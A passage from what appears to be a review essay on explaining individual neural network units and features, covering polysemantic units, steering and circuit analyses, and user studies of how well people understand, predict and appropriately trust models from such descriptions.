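A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner results. Lowering it cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, while the text remained as varied as before. This contradicts the label less directly than the Qwen result, since lowering a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, but nothing in the label suggests the "we" voice. The label is therefore only incomplete as a guide to steering Gemma, where the text was fine, but it clearly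 fails on Qwen, where most of the text was damaged. The researchers also screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other case in which steering switched the model to a different coherent style.

In the grid, lowering any one of three Qwen features by 500 left recipes and instructions intact. When all three were lowered together, 7 of the 72 texts had a recipe's layout with meaningless codes in place of quantities. None of the 360 texts produced by lowering five other trios of features had this problem. The three features seem to compensate for one another, so testing each one separately would miss their combined effect.

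### Separating meanings by what causes them

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use circuits to separate a feature's meanings. They work with *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. This makes it easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one:

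contribution = activation of the earlier feature × fixed strength of the connection

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. For some features, the researchers can use these weights alone to find the words that trigger them, then confirm each word by running the model. This worked for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. It did not work for the other features because they depend too much on context.

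For each of these features, the method runs the model on 100 texts that activate the feature. For each text, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. It then measures the overlap between each pair of lists as intersection over union (IoU) and groups texts with similar lists. A language model describes each group.

Suppose two pictures of cats activate a unit, the first through features for whiskers, fur and ears, and the second through features for whiskers, fur and a tail. They share two of four contributors, so their IoU is 0.5. A car that activates the same unit through wheels and windows shares none of these, so it goes into a different group. PRISM's grouping by topic could split a unit that fires only on "Monday". Grouping by cause should avoid this if the word activates the unit in the same way each time.

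Features in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B had 4.5 groups on average, compared with 1.05 in the first layer. A feature can have more groups than meanings, because one meaning can have several causes. For example, one feature in layer 12 had several groups, but in all of them it fired on things the text had already mentioned or marked with words such as "the" and "this".

The same calculation can run forwards, from a feature to the words the model writes next. One feature in layer 21 fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, and it helps produce "the basis of" and "based on". A description of only its triggers would make it look like a detector of a common preposition.

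The resulting descriptions still don't reliably predict the effect of an intervention. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues changed single features, the output rarely moved strongly in the direction that the description implied, whichever method had produced the description. They attribute this to other features compensating, and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits.

### What a polysemantic unit's summary should state

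A summary of a unit with several meanings should list its triggers, its effects on the output, and any differences in effect between triggers. These differences are easy to overlook because the unit passes on only one number, which doesn't show whether a cat or a car produced it. But later layers also receive the activations of other units, so the same activation can change the answer in one case and not in the other.

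Suppose the toy unit, which has an activation of 4 on daytime cats and 2 on daytime cars, is in the last hidden layer of a network that answers "animal" or "vehicle". Its only connection adds half its activation to the score for "vehicle", so it adds 2 points to that score on a daytime cat and 1 on a daytime car. If "animal" leads by 4 points on a picture of a daytime cat, removing the unit only widens the lead. If "vehicle" leads by 0.5 points on a picture of a daytime car, removing the unit takes 1 point from "vehicle" and changes the answer to "animal".

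A good summary of this unit might read:

- **Triggers:** cats and, half as strongly, cars, but neither at night.
- **Effect:** makes the answer "vehicle" more likely.
- **Differences between triggers:** removing it can change the answer for cars, but rarely does for cats.

The unit makes the network slightly worse at recognising cats, although the list "cats; cars" would suggest that it helps the network to recognise both.

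To support the last line, researchers would have to change the unit separately on pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The steering tests by Gur-Arieh and Arad and their colleagues used neutral prompts, which contain none of the feature's usual triggers, so they can't show whether the effect differs between triggers. Testing each trigger separately would also show whether the unit meets Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of polysemantic, which requires it to affect the network's behaviour for both concepts. The summary should also give the size of the change and any other units changed at the same time, since both can alter the result.

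## From a description of one unit to a user's understanding of the model

A person who shows a network a photo of their car wants to know what it will answer and whether the answer will be right. A description of one unit contains neither. It can help only if four premises hold:

1. The description matches when the unit fires.
2. The unit affects the output that the user cares about.
3. The user reads the description as its author meant it.
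4. The user can work out from the description what the model will do.

The first two are predictive and causal faithfulness, and many published descriptions fail one or both. Descriptions can also depend on the choice of probing dataset, which is another reason to doubt them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier with two different datasets, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

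The last two premises depend on the reader, so comparing a description with a unit's activations can't test them.

### One description and one answer

In the toy network that classifies pictures as "animal" or "vehicle", the description "cats or cars, not at night" matches the unit on 19 of the 20 pictures. A user given this description can reasonably expect the unit to fire on their car by day but not at night, although only two night pictures support the exception.

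The description leaves out the unit's effect on the output. The unit adds half its activation to the score for "vehicle", but someone who reads "cats or cars" could just as well guess that it supports "animal", or that it helps the network tell cats from cars. The word "night" is also ambiguous. It could mean the hour or the darkness of the picture, and a car in a floodlit car park at night fits only the first meaning.

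Even a user who knows the effect and reads every word correctly can't work out the answer, because the rest of the network contributes points too. The unit adds 1 point to "vehicle" for a car by day and nothing at night. Here are two possible cases, assuming that darkness changes nothing else:

| Points from the rest of the network | Answer by day | Answer at night |
|---|---|---|
| "vehicle" 5, "animal" 2 | vehicle (6 to 2) | vehicle (5 to 2) |
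| "vehicle" 2, "animal" 2.5 | vehicle (3 to 2.5) | animal (2.5 to 2) |

The description is equally accurate in both cases. The user can conclude only that the network is somewhat less likely to call a car a vehicle at night, other things being equal. That is useful, but it isn't enough to predict whether the network will recognise this car in the dark.

### Phrases that readers take differently

Everyday language can be ambiguous even when it looks exact. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* comments that "the explanations often need their own explanations". One of its examples is the description "years between 2000 and 2003". English speakers differ on whether "between" includes the two ends. The paper includes them, which gives four years. A reader who leaves them out would expect the unit to fire only on 2001 and 2002, and would be wrong about 2000 and 2003.

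They also counted "the year before 2002" as fitting the description because it refers to 2001, which may not occur to many readers. They left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, too, so the precision and recall they measured apply to a reader who interprets each phrase as they did. Other readers may predict the neurons less well.

Boggust and colleagues saw such misreadings among the 24 AI experts who tried their notation. One feature fires on times followed by "p.m.", and its ordinary-language description referred to hours "in the 'p.m.' format". One expert took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature needs. Another feature fires on "expected to". Its description added that the expression often indicates anticipation or prediction, so one expert thought that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated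 it strongly.

The shorter notation prevented the mistake in those two cases but caused one in another. That case involved a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences. The notation gave only the category "days of the week", so many experts wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The ordinary description included "specific events", which led to longer phrases and higher activations. Both formats described these features accurately, so the mistakes came from how readers interpreted the descriptions.

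### How many units contribute to one answer

The toy network's answer depended on one described unit and an unknown remainder. In a real language model, the remainder is large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that surprisingly few neurons are responsible for an answer in Llama 3.1 8B. With the other neurons fixed at their average activations, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents".

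For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their program found 257 neurons with a noticeable influence. The researchers then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states.

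This is good evidence that described neurons can matter to an answer. But a user would first have to find the 23 among the 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Errors also add up. If each of the 23 descriptions independently led to the right prediction 90% of the time, all 23 predictions would be right only about 9% of the time. Some errors would not affect the final answer, but the user wouldn't know which.

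For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The neuron's automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. This identifies what makes the neuron fire, but a reader could hardly guess from it that the neuron helps determine whether the model answers "Austin" or "Texas".

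A description of a small group of neurons may be more useful than a description of one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly uses together. One group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, because the other five also promote these words.

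A user who knows what this group does can therefore make a prediction that they could not make from a description of one member. The prediction is modest because anyone who knows English expects a vowel after "an", and the group's description does not specify which word the model will choose.

Most answers don't yet have even this kind of explanation. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers. This was true of at least twelve layers on 3.3% of new prompts. On the remaining prompts, the computation may involve too many neurons, or the search may have missed the right group.

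### Tested and reported understanding

Experiments are needed to find out whether users can draw the right conclusions. *Tested understanding* is a user's measured ability to predict or correctly judge what the model will do. *Reported understanding* is how well users think they understand the model, or how clear they find the explanation.

The most direct test is to show people a new input and ask them to predict the model's output. If the output is a number, the error is |m − u|, where m is the model's output and u is the user's prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) used this measure with a model that estimates apartment prices in New York. A harder test is to ask how the output changes when the input changes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants calculated a model's output for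 one input and then for an altered version of it.

Another test is to have users choose which of two models will make fewer mistakes. Users who choose the model with the clearer descriptions could be wrong, since Mu and Andreas's language network was less accurate on inputs that activated its well-described units.

Finally, users can try to spot a model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with one-bedroom apartments that had two or three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. They measured how far participants' own estimates were from the model's.

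People can do well on some of these tests without understanding the model. If a network is right about 90% of pictures, someone who ignores its description and names what is in each picture will predict 90% of its answers. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group without the description and enough cases where the model is wrong.

Reported understanding is easier to collect. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* measures "human interpretability" by participants' ratings of the formulas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning that it seems coherent and understandable, from its utility, meaning that it helps people reach a goal. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful.

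People's reports can also differ from their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw a simple model with its two weights were more confident in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than those who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Yet both groups' own price estimates were equally far from the model's. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

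### Longer rules take longer to use

Faithfulness and usability conflict most directly over the length of the formula. Adding "OR sofa" to the toy unit's formula makes it match all 20 pictures, but gives the reader another condition to check. Researchers often resolve this conflict by setting a fixed limit, such as the three concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin allow.

Two studies measured how much extra length burdens a reader. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave online workers invented rules about which food or medicine suits a particular alien. One rule might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and another might recommend fruit and grains on a windy weekend. The workers had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Because the aliens were fictional, nobody could answer from prior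 knowledge.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two tasks to the design. In one, participants predicted a recommendation; in the other, they judged whether a change in the alien's situation would make the recommendation right or wrong. Both studies varied the number of rules from 2 to 10 and the number of newly defined concepts, such as "windy", from 1 to 5. The ranges in the table cover the food and medicine versions.

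| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 600 | 900 |
| People included in the analysis | 452 | 367 |
| Extra time per line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| Extra time per new concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Time saved by writing definitions out in place | 12–15 seconds | 8–13 seconds |

The result in the last row surprised the researchers, who had expected names to help. Participants were faster when "checking the news or coughing" appeared in full wherever it applied than when a separate line defined it as "windy". Narayanan and colleagues compare such new concepts to names for the nodes of a neural network. If the comparison holds, explaining an answer through a series of labelled units would add the kind of complexity that slows readers more, because each label is a new concept with its own definition.

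Longer rules had much less effect on accuracy. In the first study, accuracy fell slightly as lines were added, but the drop was clear only in the medicine version. In the second, neither length nor new concepts had a significant effect. Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably handled harder rules by taking longer. Both studies also excluded people who failed the practice questions, who were the most likely to struggle.

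Participants rated how easy the rules were, and these ratings were more closely related to the time they took than to their accuracy. Someone who calls a long description hard to use may still understand it, although these workers also had a financial reason to prefer quick tasks.

The type of question affected accuracy more than length did. Participants in the second study were slowest and least accurate when they had to judge the effect of a change. A user who wonders whether the network would still recognise their car at night is asking this kind of question.

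These rules were correct and contained everything needed to determine the answer. A reader of a unit's formula has to work through similar logic, but the formula is partly wrong and leaves out most of the model.

Longer descriptions are sometimes better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews earlier work in which experts preferred longer rules, and points out that a page of careful explanation can be easier to follow than one dense paragraph. Here too, people may prefer a description without understanding it better, but the "days of the week" feature shows that extra words can improve predictions when they supply a missing condition.

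### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested weighted lists of concepts, which are closer to unit descriptions than rules about aliens are. Each list explains a scene classifier's answer. For "bedroom", for example, it adds points for a bed and subtracts points for a coffee table. One published example has 37 concepts.

The participants were 125 online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, divided into four groups. Three groups saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten pictures, these participants marked which concepts were present, and a program used their marks to calculate scores for four possible scenes. The fourth group saw ten example pictures of each scene instead of concepts.

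| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Model's answer predicted correctly | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

In the groups with concepts, participants marked the concepts they saw in a picture, and the program used those marks to score each scene and took the highest-scoring one as the prediction. The study used only pictures for which correct marks would lead to the model's actual answer, so perfect marking would have scored 100%. Participants reached only about 64%, because they missed concepts or marked ones that were absent. This was above the 25% expected from guessing among four scenes, so the lists carried information, but example pictures worked about as well and took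 less time. With roughly 30 people per group and large differences between individuals, the gap of three to five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also showed participants how often lists of different lengths matched the model and asked which they preferred. Lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts together got 82% of the votes, and lists of 64 got 6%. The researchers therefore recommend at most 32 concepts. That seems a generous limit on what people can use, because participants with 32 concepts recognised little more than half of those present, and even with 8 they missed more than a quarter.

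Descriptions of several units would soon exceed that limit. If each of the 23 neurons chosen for the Dallas question had a three-concept formula, the reader would have 69 concepts to check, which would take about 100 seconds at the pace of the group with 32. Checking the formulas for all 257 neurons would take almost 19 minutes for one answer.

Besides hiding the detail, designers can build a model that uses fewer features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the price model's output best when they saw it as a sum of two weighted features. People who saw eight weighted features did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights.

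### Descriptions as tools for developers and auditors

Many researchers would reply that they never intended the descriptions for ordinary users. Boggust and colleagues recruited AI experts because they consider experts the most likely to use feature descriptions. Arora and colleagues expect their method to help independent auditors. On this view, specialists use the descriptions to find faults, and everyone else benefits from a better model. For example, Mu and Andreas used their formulas to discover that a network was treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. A developer who corrected that shortcut would spare users some wrong answers without showing them a formula.

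A developer can look up how a label was produced, inspect the inputs that activate the unit, and change its activation to see what happens. Even an imperfect description can be useful if it suggests where to look, because the developer can test it before acting on it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that someone debugging a model might accept a longer explanation than a lay user would if it were more correct.

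The indirect route requires someone to use the descriptions to find a fault, correct it, and check that the model now makes fewer mistakes without new ones elsewhere. The appropriate test would compare models improved with and without the descriptions. A good result would justify the descriptions as engineering tools, but users might still be unable to tell when the improved model is wrong.

Developers also can't simply pass their explanations on to users. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The people who must act on its predictions want to know other things, such as how a prediction would change if they intervened and whether the data are reliable in their circumstances. Without answers,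 they may misinterpret or reject a sound model. This account is based on the researchers' experience and reading, and they did not measure how often this happens.

Paterakis and colleagues propose that an AI agent translate technical results for each audience. If the agent translated a unit description, the result would be a new description that could be wrong or misread even if the original was faithful.

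## What experiments show about users' understanding

The most direct experiment would give people without training in machine learning a formula or a few phrases for one unit and ask them to predict the model's answers to new inputs. A comparison group would do the same without the description. No published experiment appears to have done this. *ConSim* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet tested whether explanations made of concepts help anyone predict a model's output. (In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of concept lists, a program made the predictions from the participants' marks.)

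*ConSim* uses language models in place of people. This is cheap, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A language model that classifies a text itself will often match the answer of the model being explained, even if the explanation is useless. Chen's rule for fuzzing tests similarly succeeded without the descriptions.

Each study with people differs from the missing experiment in at least one way. La Rosa and Gilpin had participants rate formulas but not make predictions, and Boggust and colleagues tested AI experts. Other researchers showed people example pictures instead of a description, combined descriptions with other analyses, or explained a model's answer instead of a unit.

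### Predicting activations from example pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can predict a unit's activation after seeing what activates it. Participants studied nine photos that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new photos would activate it strongly.

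In an experiment with ten people, 92% of choices were correct when participants saw example photos, and 82% were correct when they saw synthetic pictures from feature visualisation. Without example pictures, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants who knew about image networks did not do significantly better than lay participants. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, but lay people could clearly do the task.

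The task was deliberately easy, because one of the two new photos was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. If a unit responds more strongly to cats than to cars, all nine strong examples and the correct photo may show cats. A participant could then be right every time without learning that the unit also responds to cars.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task with more than 1,900 online workers to compare 767 units from nine image networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photos as examples, the workers' accuracy was around 80% for every network. No network's units were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet (also called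 InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the choice harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most strongly activating photo with one at the 99th percentile of activation, and the weak photo with a less extreme one. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task did not necessarily stay easy. People had therefore learned what the strongest activations have in common, but this knowledge helped them little with even slightly weaker ones.

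Part of the drop could be explained by units having several meanings, if the examples show one meaning and the new photos show another. The researchers think this is unlikely because the activations form a smooth distribution, without a separate peak for each kind of behaviour. But a unit that responds to both cats and cars can have similar activations for each, so a smooth distribution doesn't rule out several meanings.

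### Right answers by elimination

Even on the easy task, scores may overstate what people learn. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photos from the middle of the ranking. These photos carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still see the weakly activating examples and reject whichever new photo resembled them.

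In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. A person who can rule out a photo of maize knows something that the unit does not respond to, but may have no idea what it detects.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without a wrong photo to eliminate. Participants saw example pictures of a sparse autoencoder feature, with heat maps of where it fires. Some clicked where they expected it to fire in a new picture, and others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The 377 participants who passed the quality checks saw features from six networks. For each network, the researchers picked the features that contributed most to a classifier's answers on a fixed set of pictures.

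The median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86 across networks, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. So people could often find the relevant part of a new picture. However, their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a network's features. They were most confident about features from the network DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but it had the lowest score for clicking, and people agreed least about what its features represented.

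Describing a feature and then predicting its activations would be closer to using a symbolic summary. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a small study of this kind with 21 people. It covered only two features, for bare tree branches and bodies of water, but took participants 25 minutes on average. The researchers chose both features from the most active ones and removed answers from people whose descriptions of both were missing or very vague, so the study is unsuitable for estimating how often people fail to understand a feature.

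### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

A person could recognise pictures that activate a unit without knowing which part of them matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the important part. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photo, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the grass.

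The study had five groups of 50 online workers. The group without example pictures was right 60% of the time, probably because people can guess that the main object in a photo matters. Groups with example pictures scored 66% to 67%, whether the pictures were photos, synthetic images or a mixture. Each participant made 18 choices, so the examples led to about one more correct choice per person. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored similarly.

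The researchers had picked the two positions where covering the photo reduces the activation most and least, so the difference was as large as possible. The modest result suggests that people learned little about what causes a unit to fire. Words might still do better, because "dogs' heads" names the part that matters, while someone looking at nine photos of dogs has to work it out.

In all these studies, the example photos were real inputs with known activations, so they were accurate for the inputs shown. The tests measured participants' understanding instead of relying on their own reports of it. But the tests covered only the unit or the region where it fires, and participants never had to predict the network's answer.

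### Ratings of concepts that add up to the answer

Causal faithfulness is usually uncertain, but some networks guarantee part of it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built image classifiers that contain a sparse autoencoder. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, and their design makes it possible to split the score for each class exactly:

score for a class = sum of the contributions of all concepts

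In one picture, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score, but the weight that converts a concept's activation into a contribution depends on the picture. Someone who knows yellow's contribution here therefore can't assume it will be the same for the next picture of a bus.

The user study measured how interpretable and consistent people found each concept, not whether they could use these contributions. Each of the 38 volunteers looked at 46 sets of up to ten pictures that activate one concept, and rated the concept from 1 to 5. They rated the new concepts higher than ordinary channels from a similar network.

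Participants had to judge whether the pictures correspond to "a single, human-understandable concept". A unit that fires on cats and cars should therefore get a low rating, even from someone who understands it perfectly. The ratings measure how unified the pictures look, not whether a participant could predict the network's answers.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared ratings with and without highlighting of the parts that activate the concept, using different people for each version. For concepts from early layers, the average rating was about half a point higher with highlighting. However, the published chart for this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Each group had about four people, so some of these low scores must have been due to chance, and a second group would tend to rate the same concepts higher even if the highlighting made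 no difference.

### Analyses of a language model put into words

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, come closer to symbolic summaries, because their participants read descriptions of a model's parts. ELIA is a website that analyses how OLMo-2, an open language model, responds to a prompt such as "The capital of France is". It has three pages:

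- **Attribution** shows how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output.
- **Function vectors** compares the model's activations with its typical activations for different tasks, such as translation.
- **Circuits** shows a graph of features, with a short label for each, such as "identifying country capitals".

On each page, another model, Qwen2.5-VL, explains the charts in ordinary language. The participants were 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%.

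Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the generated text helped close the gap between novices and experts. The study can't show this, because every participant saw the text. Novices might have scored 95% with the charts alone, or with help from the researcher running the session, whom participants often asked for context. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a gap. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant, but with 18 people it would have had to reach about 0.47 to be so.

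The study tested how well participants understood the pages. It did not ask them to predict what OLMo-2 would do with a new prompt. The participants were computer science students, who are better prepared than most users, but they still found the main circuit graph overwhelming and rated the attribution chart lowest for ease of use.

ELIA automatically extracts the individual claims from its generated text and compares them with the results of the analysis. On the attribution page, 87% to 92% of the claims passed, depending on the method, and on the circuits page 96% to 98% passed. But Qwen also wrote the label for each feature, and the check compares the text with that label. If a feature's label is "identifying country capitals", a claim about country capitals passes even if the label is wrong. When Eidt and Feldhus removed some of the selected features, the output changed more than when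 they removed random ones. This supports the choice of features but doesn't confirm their labels.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of a tool called SAEfarer, participants spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier through its features, looking for those linked to the label "Sports" or to the classifier's mistakes. The evaluation was open-ended so that people could follow their own strategies, and it required working in a programming notebook. Such a study can show how developers use features, but it doesn't measure whether a lay user understands them.

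### Facial movements as an explanation

Lay people have used lists of phrases to predict a model's answer, though the phrases did not describe units. Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, studied a classifier that identifies emotions from photos of faces. They explained its answers with *facial action units*, which are standard names for visible movements of the face, such as "nose wrinkler" or "lips part". (Despite the name, they are not units of a network.)

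The 280 participants formed seven groups. One saw the movements in words, one saw them drawn on a face and one saw both. Three groups saw other kinds of highlighting, and a control group saw only the photos. During training, everyone saw 14 photos with the true emotion and the classifier's answer. For each of 28 new photos, they then chose the emotion on the face and the emotion they thought the classifier would predict. The classifier got half of these photos wrong, so a participant who always gave the true emotion as the classifier's answer would have been right for only half of them.

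Participants who read the movements in words, with or without the drawings, predicted the classifier's answers significantly better than the control group. Those who saw only drawings or other highlighting did not. This result is the best evidence that short phrases can help lay people predict what a model will do.

The result is weaker evidence that the phrases explained the model. They come from a second network, which detects facial movements from the classifier's last internal layer and its scores for each emotion. The classifier does not use these movements to reach its answer, so nobody knows whether the explanation is causally faithful.

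The phrases could also reveal the classifier's answer without explaining it. Suppose the classifier labels a neutral face as surprised. Its high score for "surprise" might lead the second network to produce phrases about raised eyebrows and parted lips, and a participant reading them would guess "surprise". The guess would match the classifier's answer even if eyebrows and lips had nothing to do with the error.

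Participants' own reports did not show the benefit, since the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the classifier or how satisfied they were with the explanations. The researchers also scored whether participants expected the classifier to agree with them when it was right and to disagree when it was wrong. All three groups shown facial movements scored higher than the control group, including those who saw only drawings. People can therefore sense that a model is about to make a mistake without being able to predict which mistake it will make.

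### Predicting answers for new texts

Participants in the facial expression study could see an explanation of each photo when they made their prediction. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested whether people learn something from explanations that they can apply to new inputs. During training, participants could edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. They then predicted the model's output for new texts.

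Users' predictions were only slightly better than guessing, and access to explanations did not improve them. This was true even for a model that just adds up a weight for each word. A list of these weights describes the model exactly, so faithfulness is not in doubt. The likely obstacle is that people can't remember and add up enough of the weights.

Other tests make it hard to detect any benefit. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had people classify news articles and beer reviews without help, then predict a model's output from an explanation made of concepts. The researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so participants could predict most outputs just by classifying the texts correctly.

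*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird pictures, counts how often participants identify the bird separately from how often they predict the model's answer, which avoids confusing the two. Its participants also had some sense of their own accuracy. For one type of explanation, their confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when they were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong. Confidence was therefore more informative in this case than it was for DINOv2's features.

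### Conversations about an explanation

A user who doesn't understand an explanation could ask questions about it. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people from fields such as business, psychology and biology. Participants saw five pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with each classifier's explanation. The explanations used one of four common methods to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered. Participants had to use these examples to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures.

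They did this before and after a session of about 15 minutes. One group discussed an explanation with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose chatbot, and another with EMCEE, a version trained for such conversations. The control group studied the explanation alone. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. The table shows averages over the four methods.

| Group | Correct choices, before | Correct choices, after | Reported understanding, before | Reported understanding, after |
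|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

Both chatbots improved users' tested understanding and their own ratings of it, but the two gains were not proportional. People who talked to LLaVA-1.5 rated their understanding 0.8 points higher, a bit more than half the increase with EMCEE. Their choices improved by only eight percentage points, compared with 21 for EMCEE.

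The type of explanation mattered even more than the conversation. Before the session, participants answered correctly about 79% of the time with Grad-CAM explanations but only 21% of the time with Integrated Gradients, below the 33% expected from guessing among three classifiers. After talking to EMCEE, participants with Integrated Gradients reached 44%. Each combination of method and group had only five people, so the individual figures are imprecise.

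Chatbots also introduce their own errors. Three raters checked 30 answers from EMCEE and 30 from LLaVA-1.5. They judged about 83% of EMCEE's answers factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. Participants asked roughly nine questions each, so a typical conversation with EMCEE probably included one or two false answers.

The improvement shows only that participants learned to recognise sensible highlighting, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations. They wanted to know whether people could tell which classifier was more accurate when the explanations showed it. They acknowledge that real explanations are not always faithful and don't always help people choose between classifiers.

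## What experiments show about users' trust

Someone who understands little about a model must still decide whether to act on its answers. *Trust* is an attitude towards the model, which studies usually measure by asking people how much they trust it. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following the model's advice. Sun points out that the two can differ, since people may follow bad advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

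### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Trust is *calibrated* if it leads people to follow a model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. A user sees each answer and then decides. The share of correct decisions is

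0.75 × (share of right answers followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong answers rejected).

| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate trust | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| More trust | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Complete trust | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Calibrated trust | 90% | 30% | 85% |

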